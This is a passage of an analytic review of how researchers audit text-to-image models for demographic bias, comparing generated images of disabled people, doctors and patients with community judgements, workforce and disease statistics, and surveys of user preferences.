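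In the interviews, participants reacted to images of people of their own gender and nationality. A man from urban India saw only rural people. He found this understandable, since most Indians live in rural areas, but had expected one or two images of people like him. An Indigenous woman from Bangladesh considered the images of Bangladeshi women fairly accurate but was disappointed that none of the 50 showed anyone from her community.

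Both participants felt erased, but one's observation is stronger evidence of a skew than the other's. If a group makes up 10% of a population, a model that matched the population would leave it out of a set of 50 images less than 1% of the time. For a group that makes up 1%, this would happen 61% of the time. A small minority's absence from 50 images may therefore be due to chance, although the people affected may still find the set unacceptable.

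### Letting a community set the standard

Thieme and colleagues asked three organisations to define good representation themselves. Two were the Kenyan organisations already mentioned, and the third represents people with dwarfism in the United States. Over three months, a representative of each organisation consulted members and assembled a library of 400 photographs, with a note on why each photograph was a good depiction.

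The *Community Scorers* study used these libraries to build automatic judges. The researchers turned the notes for 100 photographs per community into prompts and used three models to generate images from each prompt. The representative rated the images from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). The researchers then trained a separate version of Phi-4-Multimodal, a small vision-language model, to predict the ratings for each community.

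The researchers tested the scorers on 90 to 120 new images per community, generated from prompts they had written. The table shows how well each method's ranking matched the representative's, measured by Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. CLIPScore and LLaVAScore are general measures of how well an image fits its prompt.

| Method | Vision impairment, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Dwarfism, US |
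|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| LLaVAScore | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Phi-4 without the training | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Community Scorer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.22 means ordering 61% of image pairs correctly, and 0.50 means 75%. Guessing would order half of them correctly. The training clearly helped, since the same model without it did no better than chance. The advantage over LLaVAScore is less certain, because it was not statistically significant for any of the three communities tested after correction for multiple comparisons.

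The researchers also tested the scorers as filters that keep only images with a predicted rating of 4 or 5. The untrained model let through 95% to 100% of the images that the representatives had rated as bad. The trained scorers did better but still let through 20% to 50% of the bad images, and they kept 69% to 90% of the good ones.

The representatives who scored the images did not see some of the worst failures, because researchers had tried to protect them by removing most images they considered offensive, such as a blind person in a blindfold or a person with dwarfism drawn as an elf. The representatives gave each image a single overall rating, which doesn't show which standard an image failed. The researchers chose this format because the representatives found it hard to rate different aspects separately. The representatives also struggled to say whether it was worse to make a disabled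 person look childish or to leave out the disability.

Even one person's standard can change. The representative for vision impairment rated some images again after six months, and the weighted kappa between the two sets of ratings was 0.54, which is only moderate agreement. Several scores fell because the representative now noticed a blindfold or an implausible guide dog. The weighted kappa between the scorer and the representative was 0.24.

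### Who speaks for a community

For each community, the same representative rated both the training and test images. The results therefore show that a model can partly learn one person's judgement, but not that other members share it. The researchers defend using a single rater on the grounds that each representative had consulted members and had the organisation's authority to speak for them. This is a reasonable way to decide whose view counts, but it doesn't measure how much members disagree.

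Thieme and colleagues describe a workshop for 16 blind and partially sighted people from Nairobi, some of whom feared that pictures of rural life would reinforce stereotypes. They also recognised that leaving out such pictures could marginalise rural members, none of whom were at the workshop. The representative later visited rural areas, met many blind farmers and added farming to the library. Two blind Kenyans might therefore give an image of a blind student in a rural school different scores, one low and one high, even though both understand it.

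The two organisations for people with dwarfism also had different priorities. The Kenyan representative preferred the term "people of short stature" and wanted to show professional achievement and leadership. The American representative preferred "people with dwarfism" and emphasised family, celebration and ordinary work. She also said that some images should show strangers staring, because that remains part of her community's experience, though others might reject such images as demeaning.

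Ghosh and colleagues avoid the problem of representation by not treating their interviewees as spokespeople for their cultures. Their interviews can show that an image upset someone and why, but not how many others would feel the same way.

### One average or separate results

Averaging all the ratings is the simplest way to handle disagreement, but it can hide the objections of a small group. Suppose eight sighted people give an image of a blind student a harm score of 0 out of 4, and two blind people give it a 4. The average is 0.8, so the image would probably pass. Reporting the groups separately would reveal the disagreement, but two people's ratings are weak evidence of what blind people in general think.

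One objection to separate results is that groups explain little of the variation between individuals. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, reanalysed eight sets of safety ratings, including DIVE. Their basic model splits each rating into four parts:

Rating = overall average + rater's strictness + image's (or text's) harmfulness + remainder

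Strictness here means a rater's tendency to give high or low scores to everything. Adding the raters' age, gender and, where available, ethnicity to the statistical model reduced the unexplained variation in strictness by only about 5% on average. Adding their cultural region had a similar effect. Similarly, in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), information about raters' demographic groups did not significantly improve predictions of how individuals would label toxic comments.

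Groups can also disagree when they are equally strict on average. For example, blind raters might score one image two points higher than sighted raters do and another two points lower. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that, without adequate cultural representation among the raters, roughly 10% of the items in their datasets would probably pass as safe even though people from some cultural backgrounds would consider them unsafe.

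Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, found a similar pattern in ratings of offensive text. In the two datasets they analysed in full, no characteristic of the raters had a clear effect by itself, but in one of them hateful words affected older people's ratings more than younger people's. Rater characteristics can therefore have weak effects on average even when people disagree strongly about particular content.

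Reporting results separately for each group also requires many more raters. Even DIVE, a large dataset, has only about six ratings per image from each ethnic group and about one from each of the 30 combined groups. If scores within an ethnic group had a standard deviation of 1.2, the margin of error for the group's average score on one image would be about one point, more than twice the overall gap between Black and white raters. DIVE has enough ratings to compare groups over hundreds of images, but too few to estimate reliably how a group rates a single image.

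Language models are not yet a good substitute for human raters. Rastogi and colleagues prompted a small model to rate the DIVE images as a member of each group would, and its scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.23 with the human ratings. Saakyan and colleagues also found current models unreliable for replacing raters, though useful for finding items on which people from different cultures are likely to disagree.

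The best way to handle disagreement between raters depends on what they are judging. Averaging works reasonably well for whether a wheelchair or a cane is visible, because most people can see it and many of the differences will be mistakes. For whether a Braille device is accurate, one experienced user may be more reliable than the average of ten people who have never touched one. For stereotypes and acceptability, other raters can outvote the people depicted, so reports should show the depicted group's ratings separately, along with how much they vary. In the rural school example, an average for all blind Kenyans would still hide the disagreement between urban and rural members.

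## Comparing images with workforce and patient statistics

Official statistics seem to avoid such disagreements because they count real people. Audits that use them as the baseline are common in labour studies and medicine, where government agencies and professional societies keep detailed figures for many specialties.

Naik and Nushi made an early comparison of this kind in 2023, with DALL-E 2 and the first version of Stable Diffusion. They took 50 images for each occupation and compared the share of women with 2022 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. DALL-E 2 came within five percentage points of the official share for eight of the 43 occupations, and Stable Diffusion did so for seven.

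Chance explains some of the misses. If a model's true share of women matched the official figure, a sample of 50 images would fall within five points of that figure only 52% of the time for an occupation that is 50% women, and 62% of the time for one that is 20% women. Such a model would still come that close for at least 22 of the 43 occupations on average, so eight is a poor result.

Yet the shares of women in the images and in the statistics were strongly correlated, at 0.84 for DALL-E 2 and 0.87 for Stable Diffusion. This can happen when a model exaggerates real differences between occupations. Suppose women make up 10%, 30%, 70% and 90% of four occupations, and a model draws 0%, 5%, 95% and 100%. The correlation is 0.96, although every share is wrong by at least 10 points. Naik and Nushi found that DALL-E 2 drew almost no women as CEOs or computer programmers, and that Stable Diffusion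 drew almost only women as nurses and housekeepers.

DALL-E 2 generated no Black people in 72% of the occupations. If 5% of an occupation's workers were Black, a set of 50 images generated at that rate would include no Black people only 8% of the time. Naik and Nushi add that even matching the workforce exactly would not make a model fair, since the workforce is itself skewed.

### Near-matches and misses among doctors

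Lee, Morcos and colleagues (2024), in *Demographic Representation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Images of Physicians*, asked five text-to-image products for images of doctors and physicians "in the United States". Of the 1,000 people in the images, 93% looked like men and 82% looked White, whereas 62% of US physicians are men and 63% are White. One product's images included no women.

The images of anaesthesiologists that Gisselbaek and colleagues generated came closer to workforce statistics, at least for one of two professional societies. Women made up 28.3% of DALL-E 2's images, compared with 29.8% of the American Society of Anesthesiologists and 43.8% of its European counterpart. The prompts named no country, so either society could serve as the baseline. The share of White people in DALL-E 2's images was also close to the American society's, at 64.2% compared with 61.1%. The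 European society collects no data on race.

That near-match on race is an average of very different results, with the White share ranging from 44% for obstetric anaesthesiologists to 96% for heads of department. Of the people in Midjourney's images, 83.0% were White and 20.6% were women. Both shares were further from the American figures, but the ages were closer.

Scimex's *AI image generators think 98% of surgeons are white and male* describes a US study in which DALL-E 2 also came reasonably close to the real demographics of surgeons. Midjourney and Stable Diffusion showed women in fewer than 2% of their images.

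Gandhi, Jung and colleagues (2026) used pictures already on the web as a second reference in *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists*. In September 2024 they generated 1,000 images with four models and collected 1,000 more from four search engines. Both sets covered ten subspecialties equally, and every prompt and search specified North America.

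| Source | Men | White | Under 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 79% | 93% | 92% |
| Firefly Image 3 | 54% | 57% | 76% |
| Midjourney 6.1 | 57% | 81% | 97% |
| Grok-2 | 84% | 92% | 64% |
| All four models | 69% | 81% | 82% |
| Search engines | 64% | 74% | 73% |
| US ophthalmologists | 73% | 69% | 46% (under 55) |
| Canadian ophthalmologists | 71% | – | 45% |

The four models' combined figure of 69% men looks accurate, but this depends on whether the prompt refers to the US or Canada, because it differs significantly from the US figure and not from the Canadian one. No single model came as close. DALL-E 3 and Grok-2 drew too many men, and the other two drew too few.

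The age result is more consistent, since every model drew too many young ophthalmologists. The US figure of 46% covers ophthalmologists under 55, while the reviewers counted those in the images who looked under 50. The US share under 50 can't be higher than 46%, so this mismatch makes the gap look smaller than it is.

The search results help trace where a skew comes from. Like the generated images, they showed too many young doctors, perhaps because younger ophthalmologists are more active online, as Gandhi and colleagues suggest. Models trained on web images could inherit that skew. But the generated doctors were younger and more often White than those in the search results, so the web pictures a user would find do not fully explain the skew in the generated images. Stethoscopes, which ophthalmologists rarely need, appeared in 17% of the generated images and 2% of the search results.

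The models did reproduce some differences between subspecialties. Men made up 44% of the generated paediatric ophthalmologists and 83% of the retinal surgeons, almost the same as in the search results (42% and 82%). For comprehensive ophthalmologists, who provide general eye care, men made up 80% of the generated images but 63% of the search results. Search results are an imperfect reference too, because Gandhi and colleagues could not verify that every picture showed a real person.

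### How the reference population decides the verdict

Choi, Chung and Sun (2026), in *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence*, compared generated images of critical-care doctors with real attending physicians, who are fully qualified specialists, and real trainees, who are still learning the specialty. Women are more common among the trainees. In US adult critical care, they make up 27.3% of attendings and 34.7% of trainees. In paediatric critical care, they make up 49.6% of attendings and 65.2% of trainees.

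In July and August 2024, the team used each of three models to generate 300 images of adult specialists and 300 of paediatric specialists. The table shows the share of women in the images and how far it is, in percentage points, from the share in each group and from parity.

| Model and specialty | Women in images | From attendings | From trainees | From parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3, adult | 78.3% | +51.0 | +43.6 | +28.3 |
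| Midjourney 6.0, adult | 9.3% | −18.0 | −25.4 | −40.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0, adult | 19.7% | −7.6 | −15.0 | −30.3 |
| DALL-E 3, paediatric | 77.3% | +27.7 | +12.1 | +27.3 |
| Midjourney 6.0, paediatric | 20.7% | −28.9 | −44.5 | −29.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0, paediatric | 60.3% | +10.7 | −4.9 | +10.3 |

Whether Stable Diffusion's images of paediatric specialists appear biased can depend on which doctors they are compared with. Women made up 60.3% of the 300 images, with a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so the model's true share of women is probably between 55% and 66%. That range excludes the 49.6% for attendings but includes the 65.2% for trainees. A researcher would therefore report that the model draws too many women if the reference group was attendings, but no significant difference if it was trainees.

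The prompt asked for "a physician specialising in critical care medicine", which could describe an attending or a trainee. Choi and colleagues designed the study around attendings and added the trainee figures later. A combined reference would be 60.3% women only if trainees made up 69% of the total. If they made up 20%, it would be 52.7% women, and Stable Diffusion would still overrepresent women.

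The result is much clearer for DALL-E 3's images of adult specialists, which overrepresent women compared with either attendings or trainees. Women make up 78.3% of the specialists shown, which is 51.0 percentage points above their share of attendings and 43.6 points above their share of trainees, with a margin of error of less than five points.

In adult care, 43.3% of Midjourney's doctors and 40.7% of Stable Diffusion's looked non-White. Neither share differs significantly from the 45.6% of attendings who are non-White, but both are well below the 55.7% of trainees. DALL-E 3's share was 90.0%, far above that of either group. The paper gives a p-value of 0.441 for comparing both Midjourney and Stable Diffusion with attendings, which can't be right for two different shares from samples of the same size. For Stable Diffusion, the published shares imply a p-value of about 0.09, which is still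 not significant.

Midjourney and Stable Diffusion generated a larger share of women in paediatric care than in adult care, as in the real workforce. DALL-E 3 generated nearly the same share in both, so its paediatric figure is closer to the statistics only because women make up more of the real workforce in paediatric care than in adult care.

The choice between qualified doctors and trainees also matters across medicine. Sutera, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI in Medicine*, generated 100 images for each of 19 specialties with DALL-E 2. Compared with practising US physicians, the model drew significantly too few women in six specialties, too many in seven, and about the right number in the other six. Compared with residents (US doctors in specialty training), it drew too few in 12. However, the physician figures came from a 2019 report and the resident figures from 2022.

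Counting specialties doesn't account for how many doctors each one has. The six specialties with too few women included the three largest (internal medicine, family medicine and paediatrics), where the shortfalls were 18, 18 and 27 points.

*Seeing Is Believing* (Hartley and Fisher, 2025) compared generated images of doctors only with trainee doctors. Women made up 53% of recruits to specialty training in England from 2021 to 2023, compared with 21% of the doctors generated by DALL-E 3 through Microsoft Designer and 14% of those generated by Deep AI. The prompts, such as "face of a cardiologist", did not mention England or trainees. Including older consultants in the reference would probably lower the share of women and narrow the gap, but it could hardly explain why neither product generated any female general practitioners.

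Microsoft Designer's images did not differ significantly from the recruitment figures in cardiology, neurology or plastic surgery. But the 1,200 images covered 30 specialties and two products, so each comparison used only about 20 images. With that few, the margin of error for a share near 50% is about 22 percentage points, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that the images match the recruitment figures.

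### Different prompts, different versions

Midjourney 6.0 drew too few women in the study by Choi and colleagues, but too many in a study that used the same version about two months earlier. In the latter study, *Representation of intensivists’ race/ethnicity, sex, and age by artificial intelligence*, Gisselbaek, Suppan and colleagues (2024) generated 100 images for each of seven kinds of intensivist, or critical-care doctor. Women made up 47.6% of Midjourney's images but 32.2% of US intensivists.

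Some of that excess comes from how the study combined the roles. It gave each role equal weight, including trainees, whom Midjourney drew as women in 98% of images. In the workforce report, general critical-care doctors outnumber surgical intensivists by about five to one, and paediatric intensivists by about the same ratio. If Midjourney's images of these three groups are weighted by the groups' real sizes, and trainees and heads of department are left out, about 38% show women, and the excess falls from 15 percentage points to about five.

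One of the study's close matches with workforce statistics is also accidental. Women and girls made up 57% of Midjourney's "pediatric intensivists", which does not differ significantly from women's 50.2% share of the specialty. But 63 of the 100 images showed children, apparently because the model applied "pediatric" to the person in the picture, so most of the people counted were not doctors.

DALL-E 3's results vary even more. Beldagli, Aydin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions*, used the model to generate 100 images of intensive care specialists in July and August 2025, and 24% showed women. A year earlier, Choi and colleagues had found 78.3% for adult critical care. Beldagli and colleagues list their lack of workforce data as a limitation, but their 24% is close to the 27.3% for US attendings.

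Under the same product name, the share of women in the images was therefore almost three times the official share in one study and nearly equal to it in another. OpenAI may have changed the product between the two studies. The prompts also differed. Choi and colleagues politely asked for an image of a physician with a stated specialty, while the later prompts followed the form "a photo of an anesthesiologist". The images alone aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations. Testing both wordings on the same day would have shown how much the prompt contributed.

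Most of these audits use one template and change only the role. Beldagli and colleagues also tried a second template that asked for ten people in one picture. Women made up 50.1% of the people Midjourney generated in these group pictures, compared with an average of about 44% in its single portraits.

Results also become outdated quickly. In June 2026, Choi and colleagues published a comparison of images from the summer of 2024 with a count of attendings from the end of 2021. The lag in official figures matters less where the workforce changes slowly, but the lag in the images is more serious because a company can change a model's defaults in a single update.

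### Official categories and perceived ones

Workforce statistics usually record the race doctors report for themselves, while audits record the race reviewers perceive. The two can differ even for photographs of real people. In the ophthalmologist study, reviewers labelled 0.6% of the people in the search results as Latino, compared with 5% in the US statistics. Latino doctors may appear less often online, but reviewers may also have labelled some of them White. They labelled 0.9% of the people in the generated images as Latino, and the same labelling problem could explain part of that shortfall.

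A useful check would be to have the same reviewers label photographs of doctors who have reported their own race. The difference between the reviewers' labels and the doctors' answers would show how large a gap to expect even if an image generator matched the workforce perfectly.

Many of these audits merge all groups other than White people into "non-White", which can hide errors in opposite directions. In the study by Lee and colleagues, Black people made up 12% of the generated physicians and 6% of the real ones, while Asian people made up 4% of the generated physicians and 21% of the real ones. A comparison of White with non-White doctors would show only that the models drew too few non-White doctors.

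Missing answers can also change the reference. In the figures that Sutera and colleagues used, 44.2% of internal medicine physicians were White and 25.9% were "other or unknown". Leaving out that last group would raise the White share to about 60%. Lee and colleagues removed the unknown category from their reference, so the two studies' figures for White physicians are not directly comparable.

### Patients with 29 diseases

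Wiegand and colleagues applied the design to patients. They used the prompt "Photo of the face of a patient with [disease]" and generated 80 images per disease with each of four products in 2024. Of the 29 diseases, 14 mainly affect a particular age group, sex or population, and the other 15, such as depression, tuberculosis and obesity, often carry a stigma. The reference figures came from the World Health Organization, large epidemiological reviews and other medical studies.

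The team rated each set of images as accurate, imprecise or wrong on three attributes:

- For sex, a set was accurate if the ratio of women to men differed from the real ratio by a factor of less than 1.5, and wrong if it differed by more than 3.
- For race, the team added up the differences between the real and generated shares of every group. A total below 50 points was accurate and one above 100 was wrong.
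- For age, both the most common age group and the overall distribution had to match. If neither did, the set was wrong.

The rule for sex is stricter for diseases that mostly affect one sex. If half of all patients are women, a set of images with about 40% to 60% women counts as accurate. If 90% are women, the accepted range is only about 86% to 93%. The rule for race is more lenient. In Adobe Firefly's images of pyloric stenosis, a stomach condition in infants, 79% of patients were White, compared with 36% of real patients. The differences across all groups added up to 86 points, equal to a total variation distance of 0.43, and the result still counted as imprecise rather than wrong.

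The images were accurate on all three attributes for only two of the 114 combinations of disease and product. Both were Meta Imagine's, for multiple sclerosis and liver cirrhosis. Midjourney got the main feature right for nine of the 14 diseases with a distinctive pattern, for example by showing patients with pyloric stenosis as children, and Adobe Firefly did so for two.

| Source | Men | White | Normal weight |
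|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe Firefly | 49% | 87% | 96% |
| Bing Image Generator | 55% | 68% | 88% |
| Meta Imagine | 48% | 28% | 93% |
| Midjourney | 42% | 78% | 93% |
| Reference | 52% | 20% | 63% |

Three of the products came within four points of the reference for sex. A model that drew equal numbers of men and women for every disease would do just as well. Adobe Firefly and Meta Imagine came close to this even for conditions that affect only one sex, drawing both men and women with prostate cancer, premenstrual syndrome and eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Midjourney made some of the same mistakes.

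Wiegand and colleagues speculate that measures to reduce bias may have caused these errors by pushing the products towards equal numbers. Meta Imagine, which came closest to the reference on race, fits that explanation. Adobe Firefly fits it less well, because 87% of the patients it depicted were White. Any such measure in Firefly must therefore have affected sex much more than race.

All four products underrepresented overweight people, who made up 3% to 5% of the patients shown, compared with 32% of the general population used as the reference. Prompts for obesity produced about 3.5% of all the images, so there may have been very few overweight patients with any other disease. However, patients with these diseases may differ from the general population, and the weight labels were based only on faces.

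### Why disease statistics make a stronger case

Intensivists can be men or women, so workforce statistics can show that a set of pictures of them has an unusual gender ratio, but not that any single picture is wrong. A picture of a pregnant man with eclampsia, or of an elderly person with pyloric stenosis, is wrong on its own, or nearly so. It would be atypical whichever country, year or career stage was used for comparison.

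The proportions also have different causes. The share of women among critical-care doctors depends on who entered the specialty, and the gap between attendings and trainees suggests that this share is changing. Only people with a prostate can get prostate cancer, and no hospital or government policy can change that. A model that overrepresents women among critical-care doctors might mislead viewers about the profession today, but its images could still match the profession later.

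Accuracy also matters in practice in medicine. Many diseases leave no mark on the face, so a portrait can show little about them except the kind of person they usually affect. Teachers use generated images of patients in lectures and reading material, and developers use them to supplement scarce training data for diagnostic software. A student or program that learns the wrong age or sex for a disease may be slower to recognise it in a real patient.

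The argument is weaker for diseases that are merely more common in one group. Multiple sclerosis occurs in people of many backgrounds, so a single picture of a patient from a less affected group is not an error. If a course showed only the most typical patient for every disease, students might overlook other patients. A set of pictures showing groups in roughly the right proportions would avoid this, but that doesn't help a user who needs only one picture.

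Race is also a less reliable reference than sex or age, because the racial mix of patients depends on where they live. The 20% White share in the study by Wiegand and colleagues covers patients from around the world, and a hospital in Munich or Boston would have a different mix. Malaria is most common in Africa because people there are more exposed to it, so its racial pattern reflects geography more than biology. Sickle cell disease has a firmer link with ancestry because it is inherited.

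Disease statistics also have gaps. Wiegand and colleagues lacked reliable racial data for two of the 29 diseases. For cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder, they had to use figures for all gallbladder and biliary diseases. The peak age for anxiety disorders ranged from 8 years for phobias to 32 for generalised anxiety, so a prompt for "anxiety disorder" has no single correct age. Some figures record when doctors diagnosed a disease rather than when it began. If doctors overlook a disease in one group, the statistics will also under-represent that group.

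## What viewers consider an appropriate mix of people

Official statistics can show how far a model's images depart from a real population, but not whether viewers want the images to match it. Most auditors choose a baseline without asking the people who use the images. In a few recent studies, researchers have asked them, mostly about gender.

### Choosing among eleven pictures

*Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions* (Richter, Krügel and Uhl, 2026) tested this with 719 US participants, representative in age, sex and ethnicity. Participants first answered 15 factual questions, such as "How many out of 10 firefighters are men?" Six were about CEOs, firefighters, nurses, thieves, terrorists and "kindergartners", apparently meaning kindergarten teachers. The other nine, on topics such as depression, disguised the study's purpose.

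Each participant then saw 11 AI-generated pictures of a group chosen at random from the six. Every picture showed ten people, and the number of women ranged from 0 to 10. Participants indicated which mix they found appropriate. Someone who believes that 80% of CEOs are men and chooses the picture with eight men favours proportional representation. Someone who chooses five men prefers parity, and someone who chooses fewer than five over-represents women.

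On average, the shares participants preferred were close to the shares they believed to be real, and differed significantly from an even split in all six groups. The preferred and believed averages did not differ significantly for firefighters, kindergarten teachers and thieves. For CEOs, nurses and terrorists, the preferred average was closer to an even split. For example, participants believed that 80% of CEOs were men but preferred about 66%. The results were similar for male and female participants, and for those with more and less sexist attitudes.

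The individual answers were much less uniform. In the table, the "usual sex" is the more common one in the group. The rows don't add up to 100% because Richter and colleagues left out participants who thought the sexes were equally common or misjudged which was more common.

| Group | Average belief | Chose the share they believed | Chose less of the usual sex, but still a majority | Chose parity | Put the usual sex in the minority | Chose more of the usual sex |
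|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEOs | 80% men | 18% | 43% | 5% | 16% | 12% |
| Firefighters | 82% men | 32% | 14% | 4% | 10% | 37% |
| Nurses | 76% women | 26% | 29% | 9% | 12% | 18% |
| Kindergarten teachers | 79% women | 30% | 21% | 3% | 8% | 33% |
| Terrorists | 85% men | 24% | 23% | 3% | 13% | 32% |
| Thieves | 73% men | 26% | 14% | 4% | 12% | 31% |

Across all groups, 26% of answers exactly matched the participant's belief, 5% were for an equal split and 12% put the usual sex in the minority. In another 14%, participants preferred a picture with only the usual sex, even though they did not believe the group was that uniform. Richter and colleagues suggest that these participants wanted a typical example more than a realistic mix.

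### How strongly do preferences follow beliefs?

Richter and colleagues conclude that users want images to reflect reality as they perceive it. They treat the 26% exact-match rate as a lower bound, because participants had answered 15 factual questions and may have forgotten their earlier estimate. About half of all answers showed a majority of the usual sex but didn't match the participant's belief exactly, and two-thirds of those were off by one person in ten. Counting these near misses as matches would raise the total to about 60%.

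Near misses are easy to produce by chance. Five of the 11 pictures show a majority of the usual sex. Someone who believed the share was 80% and picked one of those five at random would match that belief exactly 20% of the time and be within one person of it 60% of the time. Among the participants who chose one of these pictures, about 34% matched exactly and almost 80% were within one person. Preferences therefore follow beliefs, but the share of near matches overstates how closely.

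Forgetting also can't explain the answers about CEOs, because it should produce errors in both directions. Instead, 64% of participants chose a smaller share of men than they believed was real, and only 12% chose a larger one. Most people in this group wanted a larger share of women than they thought existed, though few wanted parity.

For firefighters, the averages match closely partly because differences between participants largely cancelled out. More than a third of participants wanted more men than they believed was realistic, and 28% wanted fewer.

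A regression analysis supports this more cautious reading. When the analysis accounted for whether a group was mostly male and whether it had a negative image, participants who believed the share of men was 10 points higher preferred a share only 4.5 points higher. Inaccurate answers probably weakened this relationship, but they would have to be very common to explain the whole gap between 4.5 and 10 points.

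The experiment has other limits. It tested only gender, and people's views on ethnicity or disability may be different. All the opening questions were factual, which may have encouraged participants to think about accuracy when they chose a picture. Each picture showed ten people, but a user who asks for "a photo of a CEO" usually wants one person, and a picture of one person can't show a mix such as 80% men.

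Participants' beliefs may also be wrong. Richter and colleagues report that women make up about 10% of Fortune 500 CEOs, half the share participants estimated for CEOs in general. The two figures may differ partly because smaller companies have a different mix. Still, a developer would have to choose between the official, believed and preferred shares, which could all differ. Richter and colleagues add that user preferences don't settle which mix is ethically right. They argue that developers who depart from users' expectations should say so and explain the values behind the choice.

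### Choosing a policy in words

Parity was much more popular in a study that described the options in words. Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025), in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*, asked 525 US participants which policy an image generator should follow when it depicts occupations:

| Policy | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Accurate numbers of women and men | 44% |
| Equal numbers | 32.4% |
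| It doesn't matter | 18.3% |
| More women than men, if this helps reduce inequality | 4% |
| Exaggerated differences | 1.3% |

Both studies found more support for realistic proportions than for parity, but the share favoring parity was 5% in one and 32.4% in the other. The wording may explain some of the difference. "Equal numbers" sounds fair as a general rule, while a picture of five male and five female firefighters may look unrealistic. The word "accurate" is also appealing, and participants did not have to say which numbers they thought were accurate.

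Almost nobody endorsed exaggeration as a policy, yet about 27% of participants in the picture experiment chose a larger majority of the usual sex than they believed existed in reality. People may reject stereotyping in principle and still choose a stereotypical picture because it is easier to recognise. A survey that uses only policy questions or only pictures could therefore give a misleading idea of what people want.

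### Do bias scores agree with users' votes?

*BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) compared automatic bias scores with users' votes. The researchers generated 21,140 images with five models, using 1,057 prompts in German and English that covered 151 occupations. Visitors to a public website saw a prompt and up to four images from each of two unnamed models, then voted on which model did better on bias, image quality and faithfulness to the prompt. They could also choose "Tie" or "Both are bad".

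The site collected 459 of these comparisons in one month. Klassert and colleagues converted the votes into ratings similar to those used in chess, where a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their comparisons. The table shows the bias ratings, where a higher number is better, and the share of faces that software labelled as white. The site did not offer Playground for German prompts.

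| Model | White faces, English prompts | Bias rating, English | White faces, German prompts | Bias rating, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 43% | 1050 | 46% | 1157 |
| Midjourney 6.1 | 70% | 1061 | 81% | 957 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 68% | 1033 | 97% | 961 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 87% | 954 | 94% | 925 |
| Playground 2.5 | 91% | 902 | 88% | – |

Klassert and colleagues say the automatic scores partly agree with the votes. DALL-E 3 had the most balanced images for both sex and ethnicity, and it also had the highest bias rating from voters overall. Midjourney was slightly ahead in English, but its 11-point lead means little because it corresponds to winning about 52% of comparisons, and each pair of models had only about 25 comparisons in English.

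FLUX is another exception. It drew nearly equal numbers of men and women for plain English prompts such as "a photo of the face of an accountant", yet voters ranked it fourth of the five models for bias. Klassert and colleagues infer that the direction of a gender skew does not matter much to voters. Voters may instead have been reacting to ethnicity, since each vote on bias covered both gender and ethnicity, and 87% of FLUX's faces were white. In English, the two models with the most white faces had the lowest ratings. Five models are too few to tell which explanation is right. Image quality probably doesn't explain FLUX's low bias rating, because voters ranked FLUX first for quality and DALL-E 3 last.

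The votes also can't show which mix people consider appropriate. The study defined bias in relation to "existing societal expectations", which one voter could take to mean the makeup of the real workforce and another could take to mean an ideal of equality. Klassert and colleagues also scored "Both are bad" as a draw, so rejecting both sets of images counted the same as finding them equally good. The ratings therefore rank the five models but don't show whether voters found any of them acceptable.

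Klassert and colleagues also compared the images for German prompts with figures from Germany's Federal Employment Agency. For technical and engineering jobs, every model except Playground generated a smaller share of men than the real workforce has. Overall, the team found no sign that the models exaggerated the imbalances in the German workforce.

However, the totals for German prompts seem to include feminine job titles, such as "Buchhalterin" for a female accountant. These titles specify women, so including them would make the models' default output look less male than it is. With the standard masculine titles, Playground and Stable Diffusion both generated more than 80% men. The agency's job sectors also only roughly matched the study's occupations.

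### Familiar images and varied ones

Surveys and votes reveal little about why people prefer an image. For *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025), Barve, Mao and colleagues interviewed 17 people in the United States about their expectations. Participants described or sketched what they imagined for prompts such as "a photo of a French person", then compared this with images from three models. The interviewers told them only at the end that the images were AI-generated.

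Participants often expected stereotypes but also wanted variety. One expected a Bangladeshi person to have dark skin and facial hair, and later regretted that the images of "a beautiful person" included no men. Another first said that stereotypical images of beauty matched his expectations, but preferred a more varied set once he saw it.

Participants rarely mentioned gender or ethnicity when they described what they expected. They talked about clothes, objects and backgrounds, such as a scientist's white coat or a Paris café. Yet some called the imagined manager or scientist "he" without being asked about gender. People may assume a gender by default without thinking of it as a preference.

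Expectations could also rest on very little knowledge. The participant who described a Bangladeshi person was unsure what Bangladeshis looked like and relied on how Indian friends looked. An image that matches such an expectation may seem right to the viewer even if it is inaccurate.

In the last part of the interview, participants compared images generated from nine original prompts with images generated from the same prompts after a language model had rewritten them to reduce stereotypes. They preferred the images from the rewritten prompts in 47% of the 153 comparisons and those from the originals in 43%, and were undecided in the rest. The four-point difference could be due to chance.

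The near-tie does not show that participants were indifferent to the mix of people, because the rewriting also changed much else in the images. It often replaced one person with a group, or a rural market with a modern city. For some prompts, it barely changed the demographics; all the dietitians, for example, still looked like women. Participants also often chose images they found more relatable or attractive, even when those images were less accurate.

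### Images can change what people believe

People may want images to match their beliefs about the world, but the experiments in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* suggest that generated images can be one source of those beliefs.

In the gender experiment, participants saw six images of accountants, mathematicians or tailors. Some saw only men, while others saw three men and three women. They then estimated the percentage of men in that profession in the United States. A separate group of 135 people gave estimates without seeing any images. Participants who saw only men gave higher estimates than this group, and those who saw the mixed images gave lower ones.

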